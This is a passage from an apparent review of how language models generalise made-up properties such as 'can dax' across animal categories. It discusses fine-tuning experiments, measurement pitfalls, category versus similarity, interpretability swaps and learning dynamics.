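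This comparison was stricter for smaller categories. A trial with one mammal left 51 mammals as targets, so the 51 "most similar" outsiders included more than half of the 100 non-mammals. A trial with five reptiles left two reptiles as targets, and the two most similar outsiders came from a pool of 145. Even then, the closest outsiders may be less similar to the premise items than the remaining reptiles are.

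All three models gave higher average scores to the within-category targets than to either outside group (p < 0.001). The averages ranged from roughly −0.6 to −0.2, or probabilities of about 0.55 to 0.82, so the average probability of "true" was above 0.5 even for animals outside the category. Scores also rose with the number of premise items. People show the same pattern, but Misra and colleagues give it little weight, since any learning system should become more confident with more examples. Scores for animals outside the category rose too, which suggests that some of the increase was unrelated to category.

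### Shared properties or shared category?

Birds share many properties, and stage one had trained the models on such properties, so the preference for birds could come from stage one rather than from what the models had learned about birds in pre-training. To examine this, Misra and colleagues calculated property overlap, the number of properties that two sets of items share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If robins had 20 listed properties and sparrows had 18, with 12 in common, the overlap would be 12/26, or 0.46.

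They then fitted a regression that predicted the generalisation score from the number of premise items, the property overlap, the cosine similarity, and the interaction between overlap and similarity. It also allowed for differences between the eight made-up properties and between trials. In all three models, the score rose with the number of premise items, with overlap and with similarity (p < 0.001 for each). But the regression had no term for category, and members of a category tend to share properties and have similar vectors, so it could not show whether category had a separate effect.

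A smaller experiment tested whether category or shared properties had more influence on the spread. The researchers found six animals that shared more listed properties with another category than with their own: the dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo. They taught each model all eight properties for each animal, which made 48 trials per model, and compared the spread to the two categories. For the dolphin, they compared the spread to other mammals with the spread to fish. In all three models, the spread score was higher for the animal's own category (p < 0.001).

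This rules out the simplest explanation, that a new property goes to whichever category shares the most listed properties with the premise item. Stage one could still have affected the result, because the overlap measure counts every property equally, while training may give some properties far more influence on the hidden representations than others. Some of the properties may also amount to category labels. Misra and colleagues give "a dog is a canine" as an example from their data. If stage one contained similar sentences about dolphins and mammals, it taught the models the categories that the test was meant to find.

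The conflict test didn't control for hidden similarity either. A dolphin's hidden representation may be closer to those of other mammals even if dolphins share more listed properties with fish, in which case similarity alone would produce the result. The evidence is also weaker than 48 trials suggests. The trials used eight made-up properties for each of six animals, and testing more properties on the same animal provides little evidence about other animals, so the sample size is effectively six.

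Misra and colleagues think the preference for categories probably comes from pre-training, but say they cannot be sure. One way to find out would be to leave animals out of stage one. The data included 369 other items, such as furniture, tools and vehicles, which is enough to teach the true-or-false format before introducing the daxing robin. Sobotka and colleagues dropped the true-or-false stage, and their models still extended properties mainly within the invented categories, so the effect doesn't depend on that stage.

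### Other ways to run a trial

Anyone who designs such an experiment has to decide what to score, how long to train and which weights to change. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, taught small models an invented verb in one kind of sentence ("she pilked the ball to me") and tested it in another ("I pilked you a present"). Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave places and other real items arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for everywhere in Europe, and tested whether the labels extended to places left out of the training. The studies differ from the robin trial in almost every respect:

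| | Misra and colleagues | Misra and Kim | Sobotka and colleagues | Mehri and Schütze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | Made-up property of a real animal | Made-up verb | Made-up properties of made-up items | Arbitrary labels for real items |
| What the researchers score | Probability of "true" | Average log probability per token of whole sentences | Log probability of the last word of the property | Whether the right label beats the other labels |
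| When training on the new material stops | When the model classifies every premise correctly | After a preset number of steps | After 5,000 steps | After 20 passes through the data |
| Which weights change | All | Only the vector of the new verb | All | All |

### Which answer to score

A language model gives a probability for any string of words, so one could simply skip stage one and measure the probability of "a sparrow can dax". Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) used a similar method in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*. They put a premise such as "robins can dax" in the prompt and measured the log probability that "all birds can dax" would follow, for 12,180 pairs of premise and conclusion.

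The original scores partly reflected models' tendency to repeat a phrase they have just read. After "robins can dax", the words "can dax" become more likely whatever the next sentence is about. The team measured this tendency by replacing the category in the conclusion with an unrelated one, such as fruits. They also shuffled the words of the premise to measure how much the models relied on individual words instead of the sentence. Together, the two effects accounted for 43% of the variation in the original scores, almost all of it through repetition. The researchers subtracted both effects in 2021, and in 2022 they switched to true-or-false judgements to avoid such problems.

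Prompts can also make the spread harder to measure. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) tested how models apply the properties of known categories to new members. It found that many models relied on shallow patterns in the prompt, and that some favoured an answer because of its position.

Fine-tuning a model on the premise instead of putting it in the prompt doesn't remove the repetition problem. A model trained to predict the words of "a robin can dax" will give "dax" a higher probability after "can" in any sentence. Sobotka and colleagues controlled for this by also training the models, equally often, on other properties that belonged to other items. The competing properties shared a verb and differed only in the adverb, so the test compared, for example, "hodger gruffres branely" with "hodger gruffres peedly". If training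 had only made the invented words more likely in general, both adverbs would have become more likely.

One drawback of true-or-false judgements, as Sobotka and colleagues point out, is that training a model to judge sentences is a different task from predicting words, which is how models acquire most of their knowledge. Mehri and Schütze kept word prediction but compared only the probabilities of the candidate labels' first tokens. This cancels any rise in probability that all the labels share. However, each answer is scored only as right or wrong, so a label that barely beats the others counts the same as one with nearly all the probability.

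### When to stop training

Misra and colleagues trained each model until it classified the premise sentences perfectly. For a single sentence, this only requires "true" to be more probable than "false". A premise that starts with a 0.05 probability of "true" therefore needs much more training than one that starts at 0.49, and the larger weight changes may also affect the targets more. A property could then seem to spread widely from penguins, for example, just because the model needed more training to classify the penguin sentence as true.

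A fixed amount of training gives every premise the same exposure but leaves the model more confident about some than others. Mehri and Schütze chose 20 passes because it was more than enough, and every model learned all its training items. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a study of how models that handle both text and images learn new nouns, also allowed up to 20 passes but stopped early once results on a separate set of examples no longer improved. For the nouns the models learned from text, those examples tested the same grammatical skill as the final test. Stopping this way ends training when generalisation is good, so it may overstate the spread from ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers could instead record the target answers after every step and compare trials at the point where each premise reached the same probability, such as 0.9.

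The optimiser's state can also affect the result. Adam and its variants update the model using a running average of recent gradients. Misra and colleagues started each trial with the optimiser state left over from stage one. With the setting that Sobotka and colleagues used, the first step gives the old average a weight of 0.9 and the new gradient a weight of 0.1. After five steps, the old average still has a weight of 0.59. In a short trial, some of the change in the sparrow's answer may therefore come from stage-one sentences about cats or tables. Every trial starts with the same leftover average, so researchers could estimate its effect by running the same number of steps without the premise sentence.

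### Which weights to train

Misra and Kim added "pilked" to the model's vocabulary as a single token with a random vector, then trained only that vector. *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) had also trained only the weights added for the new words. Because everything else is frozen, the training cannot change how the model processes sentences without the new word, so the model keeps all its earlier knowledge.

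The method also changes what the experiment measures. If training can change only the vector for "dax", the hidden representations of robins and sparrows and the weights that process them stay the same, so any spread depends on where the new vector ends up. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) found that the vectors of new nouns and verbs moved towards those of known words in the same grammatical class. Similarly, "dax" might move towards verbs for things that birds do. This resembles the blick in the network of Saxe and colleagues, where a new item is placed among fixed ones. Such an experiment gives little evidence about the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

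### A general rise in "true"

The robin sentence has the label "true", and nothing in stage two has the label "false", so a model can reduce its loss by becoming more likely to answer "true" about anything. Comparing birds with other animals removes some of this effect, but not all of it, because the starting probabilities may differ. The table uses invented starting values to show what happens if training raises the score for "true" by the same amount for sparrows and zebras. Log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the difference between the model's scores for "true" and "false".

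| Target | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log probability | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| Zebra | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 2.0 |

Training favoured neither the sparrow nor the zebra, but only the change in log odds is the same for both. The generalisation score after training is −0.13 for the sparrow and −0.27 for the zebra, which looks like a preference for birds. The change in log probability is larger for the zebra because its log probability started lower.

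Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) had the same problem when they studied grammar in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*. They trained 75 older, recurrent language models on 20 sentences with one grammatical structure, then measured how much surprisal (which is higher for text the model rates as less probable) fell on 50 sentences with the same or another structure. Surprisal fell more for sentences where it had started higher, so they fitted a straight line to this relationship and removed it. Misra and colleagues could have corrected for the starting point in a similar way.

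Extra test sentences can also reveal a general rise. A rise in "a chair can dax" would show that the effect extended beyond animals. A rise in "a sparrow can fep", where "fep" is a property the model never learned, would mean that training had made the model more likely to attribute any ability to sparrows. False sentences such as "a sparrow has wheels" would show whether the model had become worse at rejecting false statements. Misra and colleagues compared animals only with other animals, so their main experiment could not detect a rise that extended to chairs.

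A statistically significant difference may still have a trivial cause. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the experiment by Prasad and colleagues in two ways: with a model that tracked only sequences of up to four words, and with the original models after scrambling the word order of the 20 training sentences. Neither version allowed the model to learn the grammar from those sentences, but both produced the expected difference for six of the seven sentence types. The effects were smaller than the original ones, but the test had checked only for a difference, not its size. A similar check for property induction would be to train on "dax a can robin". If birds still scored higher than zebras, the co-occurrence of "robin" and "dax" would be enough to explain the result.

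### Word forms and tokens

The way a model divides text into tokens can distort a measurement. RoBERTa splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". Given "ostr", the ending is almost certain, so the word inflates the score of any sentence that contains it. The true-or-false method avoids this problem because it doesn't add up the probabilities of the words.

Shared tokens can also make unrelated items seem alike. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Haslett, who found that models overestimated the similarity of the Chinese words for "camel" and "tailbone", which share a token but no meaningful part. If a tokeniser split "bluebird" and "bluefish" so that both began with "blue", a property fine-tuned on one might spread to the other because of the shared token, and a researcher could mistake this for spread through meaning.

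Made-up words like "dax" also need checking, because researchers tend to assume they are new to a model when they may not be. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) looked for 1,339 nonsense words in GPT-2's training text and found all of them. One part of that text listed every possible three-letter sequence, which would include "dax", "fep" and "wug". Appearing in a list gives a word little meaning, but "wug" has also been used in psychology since 1958, when Jean Berko introduced it to test whether children could form plurals.

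Asking people whether a word feels neutral isn't a reliable check either. Chen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on choices that 60 Italian speakers had made about which of two made-up words was closer in meaning to a real one. The models agreed with individual participants between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only one model in one version of the test did reliably better than chance. A much simpler program that compares words by their letter sequences reached 66.3%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result suggests that a word can seem neutral to people and still have associations in a model.

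Familiar word parts can reveal grammatical information, so *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) used an artificial numbered tag instead. A new token with a random vector, as in Misra and Kim's study, serves the same purpose.

Sobotka and colleagues kept word-like names and controlled them closely. One of their invented names, "cokol", resembled "sokol", the Czech word for falcon. In early runs, some names made the models much less certain of the next word, so results varied between runs. The team largely solved this by supplying the verb and scoring only the adverb. The competing adverbs had the same number of tokens but different first tokens, and no two item names ended in the same token. The team also repeated each experiment with three completely new vocabularies, and ten of the twelve sentence patterns in the test had not appeared in training.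 In the robin trial, by contrast, the premise and target sentences differ only in the animal.

### Which layer and which similarity measure

To test whether similarity predicts spread, researchers have to choose where in the network to measure similarity. Misra and colleagues used the embedding layer, where "bat" has the same vector whether the sentence is about caves or cricket. Later layers can have different vectors for the two meanings, but these vectors also reflect the rest of the sentence. Sobotka and colleagues therefore averaged similarities over all their test sentences, so that the result would depend on the item rather than the wording around it.

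Trying many layers and reporting the one that best predicts the spread would exaggerate the relationship, since some layer will fit well by luck. Mehri and Schütze avoided this by choosing the layer with training items only, not the items on which they later tested generalisation. For each relation, such as which continent a place is in, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a piece of information from hidden representations) on every layer. They kept the layer whose probe best predicted training items held out from the probe. Measuring similarity after the model has learned the new property could also exaggerate the relationship, because the training may itself have moved robins and sparrows closer together.

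Like the choice between dot product and cosine, a component that all the vectors share can affect how similar two items seem. Suppose two animals have vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.99, so they seem nearly identical. If the average vector for all animals is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Mehri and Schütze subtract the average before fitting their probes. But the shared component can also carry a new property from one item to another, as the trainable bias did in the simple network. After the subtraction, similarity is a better measure of what is specific to birds but a worse predictor of the total change in an answer.

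### Real or invented items

With real animals, a difference in spread could come from how often each one appears in the model's training text, where "robin" may occur millions of times and "albatross" far less often. Mehri and Schütze counted how often each of their items occurs in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, so that they could allow for frequency in their analysis. These counts are only a proxy, because most of the models were trained on other collections. The property overlap that Misra and colleagues calculated has a similar limitation, because it reflects what 123 people thought to mention, which may differ from what was in the models' training text.

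Invented items remove this uncertainty but require a lot of training. Sobotka and colleagues put sentences about their eight items into every training batch for 5,000 steps. When they tried fewer, the models did not learn the stated facts, so there was nothing to generalise. Their results therefore apply to facts that a model has been trained on thousands of times, whereas the robin trial measures the effect of a single sentence on a model that has already learned about birds.

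## Do models follow category membership or similarity?

After training on the robin, the models in the 2022 experiments extended daxing mainly to other birds. A model could do this because it has stored the fact that robins and sparrows are both birds, or because it represents the two as similar, without using the category. Since about 1970, psychologists have debated the same two explanations for how people generalise. They have mostly studied property inheritance, such as from birds to robins, where the premise names the category.

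### Stored hierarchies and graded similarity in people

Collins and Quillian proposed in 1969 that memory stores concepts in a hierarchy, with "is a" links connecting terriers to dogs, dogs to mammals and mammals to animals. In their model, memory stores a fact such as "breathes" only once, at "animal", and people work out that terriers breathe by following the links upwards. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic illustrate the appeal of this idea in *Semantic Memory Redux* with an invented breed, the muffelet. Someone who knows only that a muffelet is a dog will expect it to bark. They know no features of muffelets to compare with those of dogs, so the expectation must come from the category.

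The rival view is that people store features for each concept and compare them. They judge an Airedale to be an animal because it moves, breathes and reproduces, as animals do. On this view, judging category membership is itself a kind of similarity judgement, and memory contains no category tree.

The two views make different predictions about penguins. If properties pass down category links, all birds should inherit a property of birds equally. If people compare features, they should attribute the property more readily to robins than to penguins, which are less like a typical bird. Sloman (1998), in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, found the second pattern, even though participants agreed that robins and penguins are both birds. Participants also agreed that stereos are electronic equipment, but when told that all electronic equipment has germanium parts, they often did not conclude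 that stereos do. Their judgements tended to follow the similarity between the two categories, in line with the feature-based model that Sloman proposed in 1993.

*The inverse conjunction fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006) reports a related error with familiar properties, so the effect does not depend on people being puzzled by made-up ones. Students answered "yes" to 72% of statements such as "All sofas have backrests", but to only 51% when the statements were about a narrower group, such as uncomfortable handmade sofas. This is an error because the narrower statement must be true whenever the broader one is.

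Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy of categories and reason from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can. They taught participants new categories and timed their answers, because following more links in the hierarchy should take longer. Three experiments did not find this delay, but it appeared in a fourth, in which participants memorised pairs of category names.

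### Varying category and similarity in language models

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether four language models with extra training to follow instructions rely on category membership or similarity. They asked the models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They gave the property in the prompt and did not change the weights, so the experiment shows which relations between items the models use when they reason in context. A property learned through fine-tuning may spread along different relations.

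The team started with 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, drawn from 44 categories. For each category they added an equal number of outsiders, half of them the most similar items outside the category and half the least similar. This gave 4,032 pairs. They did this separately for two measures of similarity, both cosines:

- Word-sense similarity compares vectors that a language model had produced for particular meanings of words.
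- SPoSE similarity compares vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. The vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors.

Similarity to "bird", as measured by SPoSE, is 0.95 for eagles, 0.92 for bees, 0.82 for penguins and 0.08 for cabinets. Comparing bees with penguins is useful for separating similarity from category membership, because bees score higher even though only penguins are birds.

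Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs for which a model preferred "Yes" for members and "No" for outsiders. The correlation is between similarity and the probability of "Yes" across all pairs.

| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity (word-sense) | Correlation (word-sense) | Taxonomic sensitivity (SPoSE) | Correlation (SPoSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
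| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Chance sensitivity is 0.5, but a model can exceed that using similarity alone, because members are on average more similar to their category than outsiders are. If the similar outsiders cover the same range of similarity as the members, and the dissimilar ones all fall below it, a model that used only similarity, with the best possible cut-off, would reach a taxonomic sensitivity of 0.75. Under the same assumptions, a model that used only categories would still show a correlation of 0.43 with similarity. All four models exceed both figures on the SPoSE pairs, so neither rule alone seems to explain their behaviour, although three of them are only slightly above 0.75. The word-sense correlations are no higher than a model using only categories could produce.

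Comparisons within each group are better evidence that similarity has an effect. Among both members and outsiders, the average probability of "Yes" was higher for more similar items. This average was mostly above 0.5 for members, even dissimilar ones, and seldom above 0.5 for outsiders. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which on average preferred "Yes" for similar outsiders on the SPoSE measure. Category therefore had more influence on which answer the models preferred, and similarity affected how strongly they preferred it. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people may reason the same way. Sloman's experiments could not show this because he never tested pairs such as birds and bats, where the conclusion lies outside the category.

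Reversing the nouns also helps distinguish membership from similarity, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions and membership is not (every robin is a bird, but most birds are not robins). When the researchers reversed the member pairs and asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are, Gemma-2-9B switched from "Yes" to "No" 49% of the time, and the other models switched 24% to 38% of the time. Failing to switch is only limited evidence against a hierarchy, because guessing that birds share a property of robins is ordinary property induction, which makes "Yes" a reasonable answer. The switching rate also depends on wording, since a different prompt raised it from 24% to 55% for Gemma-2-2B.

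### Distributed alignment search

A model's answers alone do not show how it reached them, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the part of the model's activity that represents whether one noun is a kind of the other. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

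The method copies activity from one input into another. For example, the answer should be "No" to a question about birds and orchids, and "Yes" to one about toys and dolls. If some part of the hidden representation contains only the judgement "is a kind of", copying that part from the dolls question into the orchids question should change the answer to "Yes", even though the rest of the computation still concerns orchids.

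The right part is hard to find because a network can spread one piece of information over many units. In the invented example below, the category judgement is the sum of two units, and their difference (unit 2 minus unit 1) encodes something unrelated.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum (above 0 means "Yes") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchids question | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Dolls question | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
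| Orchids, with unit 1 copied from dolls | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Orchids, with unit 2 copied from dolls | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Orchids, with the sum copied from dolls | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Copying unit 1 changes the judgement but also overwrites the unrelated information, and copying unit 2 does nothing. Only the swap in the last row changes the judgement without changing anything else. It rotates the axes by 45 degrees so that the sum and the difference become separate coordinates (apart from scale), copies the first coordinate, and rotates back.

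In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay frozen. It tries swaps on training pairs and adjusts the rotation until the model's answers match the hypothesis's predictions. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of correct answers after swaps on new pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues used a later variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which also learns how many of the rotated coordinates to swap. They trained on 3,000 of the 4,032 questions and tested on the rest.

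Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, at layer 10 in Mistral-7B and at layers 10 to 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Swaps at the first noun had little effect. Because a flexible enough search might make a model produce any answer, the team also trained rotations to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" in place of "Yes" and "No". These rotations always scored lower, which suggests that the main result reflects something in the models and not only the flexibility of the search.

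### Does the drop show that category and similarity are entangled?

The researchers then tested the learned rotations only on pairs where category membership and similarity conflict, that is, members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. The training pairs had been balanced, so a rotation that tracked only similarity would have done badly on them.

| Model | Balanced pairs (word-sense) | Conflict pairs (word-sense) | Balanced pairs (SPoSE) | Conflict pairs (SPoSE) |
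|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained rotations only on pairs where category and similarity agree, so the rotations could have relied on either. Accuracy fell substantially in every model on pairs where the two conflict, which means these rotations had relied largely on similarity. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of information are "fundamentally entangled" in the models.

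When similarity conflicts with category membership, the drop in accuracy depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Accuracy falls by 17 or 18 percentage points with SPoSE, but by only 3 to 5 with word senses.

A simpler explanation for the drop may be that the swap passes on the model's own category errors. On the balanced pairs, accuracy after a swap is always within 0.04 of the model's own taxonomic sensitivity, and for Gemma-2-9B the two are equal on both measures. If Gemma-2-9B wrongly treats bees as a kind of bird, copying that judgement into another question will produce a wrong "Yes", even if the copied part contains only a category judgement. Earlier layers could have used similarity to compute the judgement, and a single coordinate could then carry the result. The experiment supports the claim that similarity affects the category judgement, but it doesn't establish that the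 model stores two kinds of information that cannot be separated. Comparing the swaps with the model's unaided accuracy on the same conflict pairs would help decide between these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the swapped part contains more than similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues took swaps that had successfully turned "No" into "Yes" and reversed the nouns in both questions. At the last token of the second noun, the same swap produced "Yes" only 7% to 8% of the time in Gemma-2-9B and 6% to 16% in Llama-3-8B. If the swapped part contained only a measure of how alike the two nouns are, the swap would have worked in either order. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the figure was 71% to 77%, so the smallest model showed much less sign of representing the direction of the relation between the nouns.

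DAS may also find something other than what researchers were looking for. Geiger and colleagues found a part of a language model that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swaps worked perfectly, but the researchers could break that part down into the identities of the two words, with no separate representation of the relation between them. The part that Rodriguez and colleagues found might likewise represent both nouns, with later layers computing whether one is a kind of the other.

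The restriction to rotations also matters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with arbitrarily complicated transformations, the method can match almost any network to any algorithm. In one test, they obtained perfect accuracy on a grammatical task from language models with random weights. A successful swap is therefore informative only if we assume that models store information in a form that a rotation can isolate.

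### Shallow cues in the prompt

A model can also give the right answer about inheritance without using category or similarity in any meaningful sense. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models on 49,280 pairs of sentences. Each pair attributes a real property to a right and a wrong item, such as stripes to a zebra and to a horse. The models did well when the wrong item was random, but accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points when it was similar to the right one. GPT-J, the best model on similar items, reached 76%.

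The researchers then tested whether the models would apply an animal's properties to a new word. A model should give "has stripes" a higher probability for the wug after "A wug is a zebra" than after "A wug is a horse". Average accuracy was 69%, slightly above the 67% for the animals themselves. Some of this success was accidental, because models were also right about the wug in 41% of the cases where they were wrong about the animal.

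Accuracy fell to 59% when an irrelevant sentence, "A dax is a horse", was placed before the sentence about the wug. It fell to 47%, about the level of chance, when the irrelevant sentence was placed between that sentence and the question. In the second condition, GPT-J, with six billion weights, scored 26 points below chance on items where it got the basic fact right, apparently because it assigned the property to whichever new word appeared last. Misra and colleagues found that, among the models that predict the next word, larger ones showed this bias more strongly.

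Those models are from 2022 or earlier, and later ones did better when the prompt included worked examples. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* covers 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, tested on the same sentences, including the distracting one. Without examples, most still performed near chance. With up to six examples, many did as well as they did when tested on the real animals. But the examples always had the right animal in the same position, which gave the models a shortcut. When the researchers rephrased the task to ask which of the two new words had the property, several models chose by position and did badly whenever the order changed.

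The four instruction-tuned models in that study stayed above chance in both formats, although one, OLMo-7B-Instruct, favoured the first word even when every example pointed to the second. This makes the results of Rodriguez and colleagues more credible, since all their models were instruction-tuned and their prompts contained no distracting sentence. They also tested whether the models simply answered "Yes" whenever two nouns belonged together, using questions such as whether robins have feps, given that birds are daxable. The models preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of these mismatched questions.

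### Changing an item's category

Another way to test for a stored hierarchy is to move an item within it. If a model finds an animal's properties by looking up its category, fine-tuning it on the sentence "A cobra is a dog" should make it predict that cobras bark. If the model relies on similarity, it may still give cobras snake-like properties, because training on that sentence does little to move the cobra's hidden representation away from those of other snakes.

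In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 such changes, covering 164 items in 41 categories of animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles. Each change gave an item a new category from the same broad group and mentioned none of its properties. They then asked multiple-choice questions about properties that should change and properties that the old and new categories share.

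They compared three ways of making the change in Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model. The first two were ordinary fine-tuning and ROME, which stores a new fact through a targeted change to a layer's weights. The third left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with an instruction to imagine that the item belonged to the new category. Nineteen people answered the same kind of question after the same instruction.

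| | No change | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Correct on properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Correct on properties that should stay | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

After fine-tuning, the model almost always named the new category, but its answers about the properties that should change were no better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with a model that looks up properties through a single link to the category. A similarity account would predict this result, but it would also occur if fine-tuning had taught the model only a string of words. ROME did better, so changing the weights can change some properties along with the category.

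Even when the prompt stated the new category, Llama-2 7B got fewer than half of the changed properties right, so part of the problem is its limited ability to infer properties from a category. The model had no instruction tuning, and in early trials Rodriguez and colleagues found that models without it were worse at inheritance.

Powell and colleagues also report that "atypical" items were slightly easier to change, scoring 0.45 with ROME against 0.40 for typical items. They chose the atypical items mainly for being less popular, and the typical ones appear about ten times as often in a large collection of text. The difference therefore probably reflects how firmly the model had learned the old facts, and has little to do with typicality in the sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

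### Can the two hypotheses be told apart?

When the members of a category are also the items most similar to one another, both hypotheses predict the same answers. Hahn and Chater (1998) show in *Similarity and rules* that the two are hard to separate even in principle. A similarity model can reproduce any rule exactly if two items are defined as similar whenever the rule treats them alike, and a procedure for calculating similarity is itself a kind of rule.

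Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a system uses what it has stored. Applying a rule requires an exact match between the item and a more abstract description, such as "bird", which an animal either fits or does not. Similarity allows a partial match between two equally detailed descriptions, such as those of a robin and a penguin. Because different processes can produce the same answers, Hahn and Chater recommend combining several kinds of evidence. With people, researchers can observe the process itself. Cruz's *Similarity-based processing is in the eye of the inferrer* describes a 2025 study in which looking back at the place where a studied image had appeared was a sign of reasoning by similarity. In language models, swapping activations serves a comparable purpose.

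Conflict cases such as the bee and the penguin can separate category membership from similarity only if researchers measure similarity as the model represents it. Rodriguez and colleagues took their measures from outside the four models so that every model would get the same pairs. Those measures could miss similarities that a model represents, so similarity could still explain what looks like a preference for categories, as with the dolphin in the 2022 experiments.

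In fine-tuning, the tangent kernel has no separate term for category, so category membership can affect how a property spreads between two items only by making their computations overlap more. Suppose that the first number in each hidden representation is large for every bird and the other two describe appearance and behaviour. If a robin is at (3, 2, 0), a penguin at (3, 0, 2) and a bee at (0, 3, 1), the robin resembles the bee in the last two numbers and has nothing in common with the penguin there. But the robin's full dot product is 9 with the penguin and 6 with the bee, so a new property would spread more to the penguin, because the number that marks both as birds counts towards their similarity.

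Invented categories could show how large that part is. In the data that Sobotka and colleagues built, the closest items share six properties and the most distant share two, so category and similarity coincide by design. They note that an explicit label such as "is an animal" would formally be just one more shared property. Researchers could give such a label to some items that otherwise have little in common and include it in training exactly as often as an ordinary property. If a new property then spread further between items that share the label than between items that share an ordinary property instead, the label would have an effect beyond the overlap it adds.

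## How does the spread change with training and model size?

A network's hidden representations of different items separate gradually during training, so a property taught early should spread more widely than one taught later. Saxe and colleagues worked out that their linear network learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell canaries from salmon.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

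Saxe and colleagues treat the training data as a table of items and their properties. Singular value decomposition splits this table into patterns that each link some items with some properties. A pattern's singular value measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

In a dataset of canaries, salmon, oaks and roses, all four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one further property of its own. The pattern that separates animals from plants has a larger singular value (1.73) than the pattern that separates canaries from salmon (1), because the first involves all four items and the second involves only two.

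In a network with a hidden layer and very small starting weights, learning a pattern takes roughly

time = (τ / *s*) × ln(*s* / ε)

where *s* is the singular value, ε is the pattern's strength before training, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of items. Dividing by *s* puts the broad patterns first. The division comes from having two layers of weights. The update to each layer contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so a pattern that has begun to grow in one layer also grows faster in the other. Without a hidden layer, the time is τ × ln(*s* / ε), which hardly depends on *s*. For ε = 0.01, the times in units of τ are:

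| Pattern | Singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The robin vectors from the readout-only network show how this affects a new property. The robin was at (3, 4, 0), the sparrow at (3, 3, 1), the salmon at (3, 0, 4) and the chair at (0, −1, 5). Suppose the first number separates animals from furniture, and the network has so far learned only that number. The three animals then all have the representation (3, 0, 0), and the chair has (0, 0, 0). The table gives each item's answer after the network learns "can dax" on the robin at each of three stages of training.

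| Target | Only the first number learned | Other two at half strength | All three learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Salmon | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Chair | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Early in training, the network cannot distinguish a salmon from a robin, so a property taught on the robin extends fully to the salmon. As the network learns finer distinctions, the property extends much less to the salmon but only slightly less to the sparrow. Saxe and colleagues connect this to studies of children. Young children who are told that a canary is warm-blooded readily extend the property to distantly related animals, while older children extend it only to closer ones.

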